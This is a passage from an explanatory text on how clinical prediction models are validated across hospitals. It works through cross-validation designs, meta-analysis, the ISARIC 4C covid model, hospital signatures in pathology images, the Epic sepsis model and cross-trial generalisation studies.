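This design is weak because the result depends on which hospitals the researchers hold out. Suppose models built elsewhere would have AUROCs of 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.70 at the six hospitals. Researchers who held out the first two would report an average of 0.825, while those who held out the last two would report 0.73. There are 15 possible pairs, and a researcher who has tried only one can't tell whether it was an easy one. Adding patients doesn't solve this, because the test still covers only two hospitals.

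Collins and colleagues accept a geographic split, like other splits, only when the dataset is very large and the model is slow to refit. A geographic split leaves some hospitals' patients out of the data used to build the model, and including those patients might have helped the model work more widely.

### Holding out each hospital in turn

They recommend internal-external cross-validation instead. For the six trauma hospitals, it works like this:

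1. Set one hospital aside.
2. Build a model on the other five, repeating every step of the model building.
3. Measure the model's AUROC and calibration at the hospital set aside, with standard errors.
4. Do the same for the other five hospitals.
5. Pool the six results with a random-effects meta-analysis, and calculate a prediction interval for a new hospital.
6. Build the final model on all six hospitals in the same way.

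Researchers train the final model on data from every hospital and see how much the scores vary between hospitals. They can investigate the hospital with the score of 0.70, which might record blood pressure only after giving fluids. Collins and colleagues mention that researchers may end up dropping such a hospital and developing a new model. That needs a good reason, such as faulty records, because dropping a hospital just for its low score would raise the average without improving the model anywhere.

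A *random-effects meta-analysis* assumes that each hospital has its own true AUROC and that these true values vary around an average. The observed scores then differ for two reasons: real differences between hospitals, and chance in which patients each hospital happened to treat. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, each score here has a standard error of about 0.02, so the calculation is short:

- The average AUROC is 0.78.
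- The variance of the six scores is 0.00228. Chance accounts for 0.02², or 0.0004, which leaves 0.00188 for real differences. Statisticians call this remainder τ². Its square root, 0.043, is the standard deviation of the true AUROCs.
- The standard error of the average is √(0.00228 / 6), or 0.0195, so the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.74 to 0.82.
- The 95% *prediction interval* for a new hospital is 0.78 ± 2.78 × √(0.00188 + 0.0195²), which runs from 0.65 to 0.91.

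A seventh hospital considering the model needs the prediction interval, because the average is fairly certain but the model could be mediocre or excellent at that particular hospital. Even with unlimited patients from the same six hospitals, the interval would extend about 0.13 either way, because most of its width comes from real differences between hospitals. More hospitals would help narrow the interval, since the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because six hospitals give only a rough estimate of τ². With three hospitals, the multiplier would be 12.7 and the interval would cover every possible AUROC.

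When hospitals differ in size, each hospital's score gets a weight of 1/(SE² + τ²), where SE is the score's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the model's true performance across hospitals. If τ is 0.05, a hospital with a standard error of 0.01 gets about twice the weight of one with a standard error of 0.05. If the researchers ignored the real differences between hospitals by setting τ to zero, it would get 25 times the weight, and the largest hospital could dominate the result.

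### A covid-19 model in nine British regions

The ISARIC 4C Deterioration model uses 11 routine predictors, including age, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, to predict whether an adult in hospital with covid-19 will need breathing support or critical care, or will die. Gupta, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model*, used data on 74,944 patients from 260 hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales, about 43% of whom deteriorated.

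The researchers divided the hospitals into nine regions. They held out each of eight in turn and kept the ninth, London, with 8,239 patients, for a final test. The AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in the eight regions (0.76 pooled) and 0.77 in London.

Unlike in the procedure above, they chose the 11 predictors once, using data from all eight regions, so each held-out region's data had influenced the choice. The model performed just as well in London, whose data were not used to choose the predictors, so this leak probably made little difference.

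The regions differed more in *calibration-in-the-large*, which compares the number of events a model predicts with the number that occur. It is measured on the log-odds scale and is 0 when the two numbers match and negative when the model predicts too many events. It ranged from −0.19 in Scotland and South West England to 0.15 in Wales. For patients with a predicted risk of 43%, these values correspond to actual risks of about 38% and 47%. The published figures imply a rough prediction interval of −0.3 to 0.3 for another British region, or actual risks from about 36% to 50% at the same predicted risk.

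Knight, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19*, tested the finished model on 76,588 patients from the second wave and found the same pattern. Across the nine regions, the AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.78 and calibration-in-the-large from −0.15 to 0.19. They also reported I², the share of the variation between regions that chance doesn't explain, as 57% for the AUROC and 93% for calibration-in-the-large. In the trauma example, I² is 0.00188/0.00228, or 82%. I² can be high even when the differences between regions are small. Most regions in the COVID-19 study had thousands of patients, so chance caused little variation and even small real differences could account for most of it.

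The model therefore ranked patients well across Britain, but estimated the overall level of risk less accurately. A region can correct the level by re-estimating one number, the model's intercept, from its own patients. Gupta and colleagues tried this and found small improvements in calibration.

### Cancer slides that reveal their hospital

Microscope slides of tumours are a much less reassuring case. A laboratory preserves the tissue, cuts it into thin sections, then stains and scans them, and each step varies between hospitals. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive used in much of this research, contains slides from hundreds of sources.

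In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to identify which hospital had submitted a slide. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for one type of kidney cancer. A network given the patients' clinical characteristics instead of the slides averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients probably explain little of the first network's performance. Standardising the slides' colours lowered its scores, but they still averaged above 0.85. A study of pneumonia found that networks can also recognise hospitals from X-rays.

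Recognising the hospital becomes a problem when outcomes differ between hospitals. If most patients with a certain mutation come from one hospital, a network can predict the mutation from the way that hospital stains its slides. This shortcut raises the test score under a random split, because the training and test sets both contain slides from that hospital.

To measure the effect, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 targets, including mutations, tumour stage and survival, in six groups of cancers. They ran three-fold cross-validation both in its standard form, which made folds without regard to hospital, and in a *preserved-site* form, which kept all of a hospital's slides in one fold. The AUROC was 0.069 lower on average with preserved sites. Of the 56 targets the networks could predict under standard cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUROC with preserved sites and 20 could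 no longer be predicted.

| Target and cancer | AUROC, standard | AUROC, preserved-site |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, bowel | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucus-producing tumour, bowel | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *PIK3R1* mutation, lung (squamous) | 0.614 | 0.386 |
| Three years without progression, lung (squamous) | 0.589 | 0.485 |

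Under preserved-site cross-validation, models could still predict most targets that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade and the two main forms of breast cancer. They could also still predict some mutations, including *BRAF* in bowel cancer, which earlier models had predicted in outside data. This method may therefore be an easy way to find the targets worth testing elsewhere.

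In another experiment, Howard and colleagues took slides from a single hospital and changed the colour of 23 of them by at most 5%. A network picked out the altered slides with an AUROC of 1.00, and converting the images to greyscale lowered this only to 0.934. A network can therefore recognise a hospital from small differences in staining.

The 0.069 may include effects other than this shortcut, however. Some of the mutations were rare, so their scores could have changed by chance. A real link between tissue and outcome that exists at only one hospital would also disappear when that hospital is held out.

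### Balancing the folds

Assigning whole hospitals to folds at random can leave one fold with most of the patients who have the outcome. Howard and colleagues avoid this with a *quadratic programme*, a method that finds the choice with the smallest sum of squares. For each fold and each outcome group, they take the number of patients in the fold, subtract the number it would have if the group were spread evenly, and square the difference. In symbols, they minimise

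error = Σ (Σₛ mₛ꜀ × nₛբ − Nբ / k)²

The outer sum runs over all folds c and outcome groups f, and the inner sum over all hospitals s. Here nₛբ is the number of patients in group f at hospital s, Nբ is the total in that group, and k is the number of folds. The program sets mₛ꜀ to 1 if it puts hospital s in fold c and to 0 otherwise. Each hospital must go into exactly one fold.

Suppose four hospitals have 100 patients each, and 40, 10, 30 and 20 of them have a mutation. With two folds, each should contain 50 patients with the mutation and 150 without.

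| Hospitals in the first fold | With mutation, by fold | Without mutation, by fold | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 50 and 50 | 150 and 150 | 0 |
| First and fourth | 60 and 40 | 140 and 160 | 400 |
| First and third | 70 and 30 | 130 and 170 | 1,600 |

The program would choose the first row. Checking every option by hand soon becomes impossible, since 20 hospitals can go into three folds in about 3.5 billion ways.

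The method matched the balance of standard cross-validation for 32 of the 58 targets. At least one fold was badly unbalanced for seven targets, all in the bowel cancer data, which came from fewer hospitals. For one bowel cancer target, a single organisation had supplied most of the patients with a known result, so one fold held over three-quarters of them.

Other researchers use a quicker method that assigns hospitals one at a time. Its result depends on the random seed, so *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (2026) repeats the whole cross-validation with four more seeds. The paper separately lists cancer types that came from only one source, because a model can't learn to recognise them when that source is held out.

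Researchers also need to know which slides come from the same hospital. TCGA gives a contributor a separate code for each study it takes part in. The development data in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) had 395 codes but only 147 named sources. If researchers pool slides from several cancers and group them by code, slides from one hospital can end up in both the training and test sets.

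### Do newer pathology models still recognise the hospital?

Many researchers now start from a *foundation model*, a large network pretrained on a huge set of unlabelled slides. It turns each image into a list of numbers, and researchers train a small classifier on those numbers. It is still easy to identify which hospital a slide came from using these numbers, even when the model was pretrained on slides from many sources.

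De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models on images of five cancer types from five medical centres. A simple classifier using the output of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. They also looked at the 50 images most similar to each image, according to each model. Virchow2 was the only model for which these images shared the cancer type more often than the centre.

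Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found much the same in 20 models, using lymph node images and ignoring matches from the same slide. Balanced accuracy at identifying the centre an image came from ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. They also compared each image's distance to images with the same diagnosis from other centres and to images with a different diagnosis from the same centre. The same-centre images with a different diagnosis were at least as close for 9% of images in the best model on this measure and 99% in the worst.

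A model can encode which hospital the data came from without relying on that information. Grisi and colleagues tested this by gradually strengthening the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data. Accuracy fell most for the models whose output depended more on the hospital than on the diagnosis. Researchers should therefore check how outcomes vary between their hospitals, even when they use a recent foundation model.

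Further training can reduce a model's dependence on the hospital. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) trained ten models further to make them less sensitive to staining and scanners. They used an index that runs from 0, when the hospital dominates, to 1, when the biology does. On images from five Dutch centres not used in that training, the average rose from 0.52 to 0.81. Performance on other tasks mostly improved too. However, one model reached only 0.24, and most of the researchers work for Waiv, the company that developed the method.

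*When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) examines the hospital's effect on predictions of a clinical target, the number of mutations in a tumour. Five foundation models had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 across all patients, but only 0.60 to 0.69 when each patient was compared only with others under the same TCGA source code. This drop overstates the hospital's role, because each code covers only one cancer type and some cancers have many more mutations than others.

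### What the held-out hospitals have in common

A prediction interval for a new hospital assumes that the hospital comes from the same population as those in the dataset. The British regions in the ISARIC study all shared a national health service. Wirth, Goetschi and colleagues (2022), in *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score*, applied the model to 546 patients at a hospital in Zurich, of whom only 24% deteriorated. The AUROC was 0.78, as good as in Britain, but calibration-in-the-large was −0.39, outside the rough interval for a new British region.

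The patients in Zurich were younger, and the hospital had transferred some severely ill patients elsewhere during the first wave. It also had no data on urea, one of the model's 11 predictors, so the researchers left it out, which may have changed the predicted risks. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to −0.18. But testing the model on each British region in turn could not have shown the effect of Swiss admission practices or of a missing blood test.

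Shared record-keeping can hide problems in the same way. Dippel, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure*, report that their model performed robustly across hospitals. All 42,820 patients came from six hospital sites in one Swedish region, and the model uses procedure codes from a Swedish system. A hospital abroad would have to translate its own codes first, and testing on held-out Swedish hospitals can't show how much that would reduce accuracy. Similarly, if all six trauma hospitals used software from one vendor that entered a normal consciousness score whenever staff left the field blank, the model would learn from those false entries. It would pass the test at every held-out hospital but might fail at a hospital with different software.

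A shared research protocol makes hospitals look more alike than they are in daily practice. Staff at every ISARIC hospital filled in the same form, whereas a hospital using the model would probably rely on its routine records. Hospitals and patients that take part in research may also differ from those that don't. Even two trials of the same treatment can differ, as tests of models that predict how patients with schizophrenia respond to treatment have shown.

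Researchers can test some of these differences by holding out larger units. The CRASH-2 data, for example, came from 40 countries. If researchers hold out one hospital, others from the same country usually remain in the development data, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a new country. Holding out each country in turn would test that directly, though every patient would still have been treated under the same trial protocol.

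## What does testing on outside data show, and what does it leave open?

Suppose a seventh trauma centre, in another country, is considering the model built from the six hospitals' records. The internal-external cross-validation did not include this centre's patients, so the centre can use their records for an external validation of the finished model.

### Running the test

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, continue the series that Collins and colleagues began and explain how to run such a test. Applied to the seventh centre, their advice comes to this:

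1. Obtain the finished model, its rules for preparing the data and any threshold for flagging patients, and freeze all of them.
2. Define the target population, here every adult who arrives with a serious injury, and select the test patients by the same rule.
3. Match the centre's records to the model's predictors and outcome.
4. Calculate how many patients the test needs.
5. Run the model on all of them and report its discrimination, calibration and usefulness, with confidence intervals.

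Many existing datasets fail at the second step. UK Biobank, a large British research database, enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so testing a model on it doesn't show how well the model performs in younger or older people.

In the third step, the centre has to use the values staff had at the moment of prediction. Some predictors may be missing altogether, as urea was in the Zurich test of the ISARIC 4C model. If the developers gave a rule for missing values, the centre should test the model with that rule. Most developers give none, so the centre may have to try several reasonable rules.

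The centre should not refit the model. If the predicted risks are too high, it can adjust the intercept, but it should report the original result first and test the adjusted model on new patients.

### Discrimination, calibration and usefulness

Riley and colleagues work through two examples. The first model predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. It was developed on trial patients from the western United States and tested on the rest of the patients in the same trial. Strictly speaking, this is a geographic split, but the calculations are the same. The second model predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years, and was developed on Dutch patients and tested on German patients.

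| | Death after a heart attack | Return of breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Development patients | 2,188 | 1,546 |
| Test patients | 38,642 | 686 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Observed events divided by predicted events | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| Calibration slope | 0.72 | 1.10 |

The heart attack model predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths, but its slope of 0.72 means its predictions were too extreme. Above a predicted risk of about 20%, fewer patients died than it predicted. The breast cancer model had a slope close to the ideal of 1, yet 27% more cancers returned than it predicted. Checking only the total or only the slope would have missed one of these problems, so Riley and colleagues also want a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk. Plotting ten groups of patients is not enough. In the heart attack data, nine of the ten had predicted risks below 20%, so the plot showed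 little of the range where the model's predictions were too high.

Whether these errors matter depends on when doctors would act. *Net benefit* measures a model's usefulness at a chosen threshold:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

Here t is the threshold. A doctor who acts at a risk of 20% accepts four false positives for every true positive, so each false positive subtracts a quarter of a true positive. Among the six trauma patients in the AUROC example, the model flagged both who died and one survivor, so its net benefit is (2 − 0.25) / 6, or 0.29. Treating all six gives (2 − 4 × 0.25) / 6, or 0.17, and treating nobody gives 0.

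Despite its poor slope, the heart attack model did better than treating everyone or no one at every threshold up to 44%, because few doctors would treat a patient at 60% risk differently from one at 40%. At thresholds below 38%, the breast cancer model was no better than treating everyone.

### How many patients does the test need?

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes. They recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, considered such rules a starting point and preferred a separate calculation for each model. Researchers decide how precisely they want to estimate each performance measure, calculate how many patients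 each estimate requires, and use the largest number.

Their example is a new test of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model, assuming that 43% of patients deteriorate. The ratio of observed to predicted events is the easiest measure to work out by hand. If the model is well calibrated, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about √((1 − p) / (n × p)), where p is the share of patients with the outcome and n the number of patients. A 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.12 requires a standard error of 0.056, so

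n = (1 − 0.43) / (0.43 × 0.056²) = 423

Estimating the AUROC with a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients, and estimating net benefit at a threshold of 30% requires 407. Estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide requires the most, so the study should have at least 949 patients. About 408 of them would deteriorate, which is twice the number in the larger rule of thumb. If 5% of patients are likely to have missing data, the researchers should recruit 999.

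In simulations, Riley and colleagues drew samples of 100 patients for whom the model was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate still ranged from about 60% to 100% across samples. With 949 patients, observed rates varied by only 5 to 15 percentage points for most predicted risks. Narrowing the confidence interval for the calibration slope from a width of 0.3 to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and improve the calibration curves only slightly.

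The AUROC needs the fewest patients of the main measures here, so a study can measure discrimination well but calibration only roughly. This helps explain why the Zurich test, in which only about 130 patients deteriorated, gave an imprecise estimate of calibration.

### Similar patients or different ones?

Knight and colleagues tested the ISARIC model on second-wave patients in Britain. This was mainly a test of its reproducibility, because the patients and hospitals resembled those used to develop it. The Zurich researchers tested its transportability to another country and health system.

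If a model fails on patients similar to those it was developed on, the most likely causes are overfitting or a recent change in care. If it fails on different patients, it may still be a good model for the population it was developed on.

Researchers should therefore report how alike the two groups are. They can measure this by training a second model to guess which dataset each patient came from. An AUROC near 0.5 means the groups look alike on the recorded predictors, and one near 1 means they differ greatly. This check can't show whether a predictor has the same relationship with the outcome in both groups.

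According to Riley and colleagues, most external tests use whatever data are available or easy to collect locally. This convenience determines what the test can show, which may not be what a hospital needs to know.

### The Epic Sepsis Model, version 1

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and can trigger an alert when the score passes a threshold. Version 1 is a form of logistic regression, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

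In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of only 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined that result with those of two other studies and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). They give the total as 922,754 patients, but this counts some people more than once, since the 38,455 Michigan stays belonged to 27,697 people.

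The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across 11 sets of results. The I² was 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the variation between sites. Based on these results, a rough 95% prediction interval for the AUROC at another hospital is 0.50 to 0.80, or from no better than guessing to fairly good. That interval may be too narrow, because nine of the 11 sets came from one hospital network and the other two from the University of Michigan.

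Epic and the outside researchers partly measured different things. A member of the 2021 team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside study that also used diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

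Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because of their suspicion. Dutta and colleagues cite another study in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers used only scores from before treatment.

The alerts also often came too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. In half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. Over the whole visit, the model had a sensitivity of 41.5% and a positive predictive value of 31.4%. When the researchers counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, sensitivity fell to 14.7% and positive predictive value to 7.6%.

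### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and a hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four US health systems.

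| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, by encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC, by single prediction (next 4 hours) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
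| AUROC, by single prediction (whole stay) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Version 2 is better than version 1, but comparing these AUROCs with the earlier 0.65 exaggerates the improvement. Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 at the same four health systems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Many of their patients made only a short emergency visit, and such patients are easy to rank below very sick ones. In Dutta and colleagues' test of version 2, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department.

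The same threshold can also give different sensitivity at different hospitals. A score of 25, which Epic suggests as a starting threshold, would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases in the Michigan analysis and more than 60% at Emory. To make the sites comparable, Wong and colleagues used the test patients to choose a threshold for each site that gave 60% sensitivity. Their specificities and positive predictive values therefore describe a hospital that already knows which score achieves this. Testing a threshold fixed in advance would also show how far the sensitivity strays from its target.

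All four health systems had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on. The researchers then tested it on later patients, so the test was partly temporal. The results are good evidence for a health system that plans to do the same, but they can't show how Michigan's tuned version would perform in Oregon, or how the model performs without tuning. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends fine-tuning on at least 35,000 encounters, which a small hospital may not have.

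Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86 over 31,951 hospital stays, well within the range for the tuned versions. But they defined and scored sepsis differently from Wong and colleagues, so comparing the two results can't show whether tuning helps.

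### Patients and predictions that the score leaves out

Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time had no usable score, so the researchers excluded them. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases.

At Michigan, 69.9% of sepsis cases remained after this exclusion, and the model flagged 60% of them, or 42% of the cases before the exclusion. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that an alert would have added nothing. But a hospital needs the figures that include them to estimate how many of its sepsis patients will get a warning.

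The AUROC also depends on what counts as one prediction. A patient who stays for three days gets 288 scores. When researchers score by encounter, they keep only one of these, usually the highest before sepsis or discharge. When they score by prediction, they check whether sepsis followed each score within a set time. At Michigan, scoring by prediction with a four-hour window lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.75. The positive predictive value fell to between 2% and 4% across the four health systems, so staff would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within four hours.

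Tuttle and colleagues found a larger gap. The AUROC was 0.86 when scored by hospital stay but 0.62 when scored by prediction, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24. They argue that scoring by stay makes the model look too good. For patients with sepsis, scoring by stay used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so earlier false alarms did not count. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

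Part of their larger drop probably comes from how they averaged the results. They calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, so the score didn't benefit from high model scores and sepsis both being most common early on. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53.

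The best way to score a model depends on how it is used. Scoring by stay is reasonable for a hospital that uses the model to put patients on a watch list, but scoring by prediction is much closer to what a nurse who has to respond to each alert will experience.

A model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on patients from early 2023 at one Massachusetts health system and ran it silently on 198,494 encounters in 2024. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. With the same model and patients, changing the definition shifted the AUROC by up to 0.09, almost as much as it varied between the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study.

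Wong and colleagues tested a live system, so its alerts may have affected the results. Their definition of sepsis requires a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, the patient counts as a correct prediction. This effect was probably small, because they found no clear change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from version 1. A silent test, in which doctors don't see the alerts, avoids this problem.

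Even a perfect measurement of accuracy would not show whether the alerts help patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests they might help. It compared patients treated before and after a hospital introduced alerts based on the Epic model, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower afterward. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may record more of the mild cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts helped no one.

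### When "external" data are not external

Some papers call their test data external when it isn't. In *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, to develop a small neural network that predicts death within 28 days from two blood measures. They then tested it on 73 patients from their own hospital in Liuzhou, China, which they call internal validation, and on 650 patients from MIMIC-IV, which they call external validation across institutions.

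These labels are reversed. The Chinese patients were the external group. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so moving from one to the other does not test the model at a new institution. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV begins in 2008, so the same hospital stay can appear in both. Gan and colleagues state that their two groups do not overlap, but even then the comparison would at best be a temporal test at one hospital.

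It is also unclear whether the 650 patients came from MIMIC-IV. The paper reports 287 deaths and 363 survivors among them, the same numbers it gives for the part of MIMIC-III that the researchers set aside at random. If these are the same patients, the "external" result comes from a random split.

The reported accuracy of 92% can't be right either. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of patients who died and who survived, so it has to lie between them. With a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%, it would be about 83%.

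The Liuzhou test is the more relevant one, but it is weak. Only 31 of the 73 patients died, far below the minimum of 100. The reported confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.812 runs from 0.765 to 0.859, less than half the width given by Hanley and McNeil's formula for so few patients. The researchers also included only fully conscious, cooperative patients and excluded those with cancer or other serious organ disease. Sepsis often causes confusion and often strikes people who are already ill, so the test left out many of the patients an emergency department would want to use the model on.

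Readers can catch such errors by checking which hospital supplied each dataset and in which years. Researchers could still use MIMIC-IV to test a model trained on MIMIC-III. If they included only patients whose three-year date range begins in 2014 or later, they would avoid most of the overlap and could report the result as a temporal test.

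## How much do scores change when only the test set changes?

Outside researchers measured lower scores for version 1 of Epic's sepsis model than the company had reported, but some of them also defined sepsis differently, so new patients may explain only part of the gap. To isolate the effect of the test patients, researchers need to keep the outcome, predictors and fitting method the same and change only the split. Two teams have each done this with four designs, one using schizophrenia drug trials and the other using stool samples from people with and without bowel cancer.

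### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) combined data from five international trials. Two enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, one enrolled adults in their first episode, one enrolled older adults, and one enrolled teenagers. All five trials measured symptoms on the same scale and collected similar data at the start. Of the 1,513 patients with complete measurements, 34% met standard criteria for remission after four weeks.

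The researchers tried to predict remission from 217 predictors, including symptom scores, psychiatric history, blood tests and the treatment each patient received. They used an *elastic net*, a form of regression that limits overfitting by shrinking the predictors' weights and setting many to zero. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, on which random guessing would score 0.50.

| Patients used for testing | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Significantly better than chance |
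|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out folds from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after building on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Chekroud and colleagues' abstract contrasts high accuracy within a trial with chance-level accuracy outside it. The high accuracy is the 0.72 in the first row, which is apparent performance. Cross-validation within a trial gave 0.60, so two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 occurred without any change of trial. Testing on a different trial lowered the score by a further 0.06, or perhaps slightly less. The 0.60 is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same folds to pick the best of 400 settings and to calculate the score.

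"Chance-level" is also slightly too harsh. The average outside the original trial was 0.54, and some of the test sets were too small to show whether the model was weak or no better than chance. Only 24 of the 99 older adults went into remission, so the margin of error for that trial is about 11 percentage points.

The last row is the most discouraging. Pooling four trials gave the models more patients to learn from (1,032 to 1,414, compared with 99 to 481 in a single trial) and more varied ones, but the average score didn't rise. The same was true with three other definitions of patient improvement and with random forests.

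They offer three explanations:

- The patients may differ too much between trials, since the diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. However, the models did little better between the most similar trials. The three successful pairs all involved trials of adults, but they didn't consistently succeed under the other definitions of improvement.
- The trials may not have collected the right data, or enough of it. For example, the predictors left out patients' social circumstances, which had helped to predict outcomes in earlier research.
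- Outcomes may depend on the context, such as how a trial recruits and treats its patients. These features are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model built on one trial can't learn their effects. Yet these were carefully controlled trials run by large companies, and ordinary clinics probably differ more.

The data aren't enough to determine which of the three explanations is right. The second would also account for the poor cross-validated scores, which are harder to explain with the other two.

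The cross-validated models started with a weak signal, so this result may not apply as well to stronger models. They were only 0.10 better than chance, so losing 0.06 removed more than half of their predictive ability. A model that starts at 0.85 could lose the same amount and still be useful. The ISARIC model for covid-19 ranked patients as well in Zurich as in Britain, and some of its predictors, such as oxygen saturation, directly measure how ill a patient already is.

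Even among models for psychosis, the drop in performance on outside data varies. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis*, a 2025 review, found four models of patients' daily functioning that researchers had tested on outside data. All four did worse on that data than on their original data. One lost only 2.3% in accuracy, while another's balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% to 59.3%.

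Chekroud and colleagues call their findings a potential concern for prediction models throughout medicine. The findings are good evidence that a weak cross-validated result may not hold up in a different trial, but they can't show how much a strong model's performance will drop.

### Bowel cancer and gut bacteria

The signal was much stronger in *CRC-TrustBench* (Zhang, Cidan and colleagues, 2026). *CRC-TrustBench* used the mix of bacteria in stool samples to distinguish 897 people with colorectal cancer from 1,056 healthy people. The samples came from 15 studies in 10 countries. The researchers held out random samples, then each study in turn, then each country in turn, and repeated the random split with 30 seeds.

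| Test design | AUROC, boosted trees | AUROC, elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| One random split | 0.874 | 0.865 |
| Average of 30 random splits | 0.857 | 0.842 |
| Average across held-out studies | 0.827 | 0.809 |
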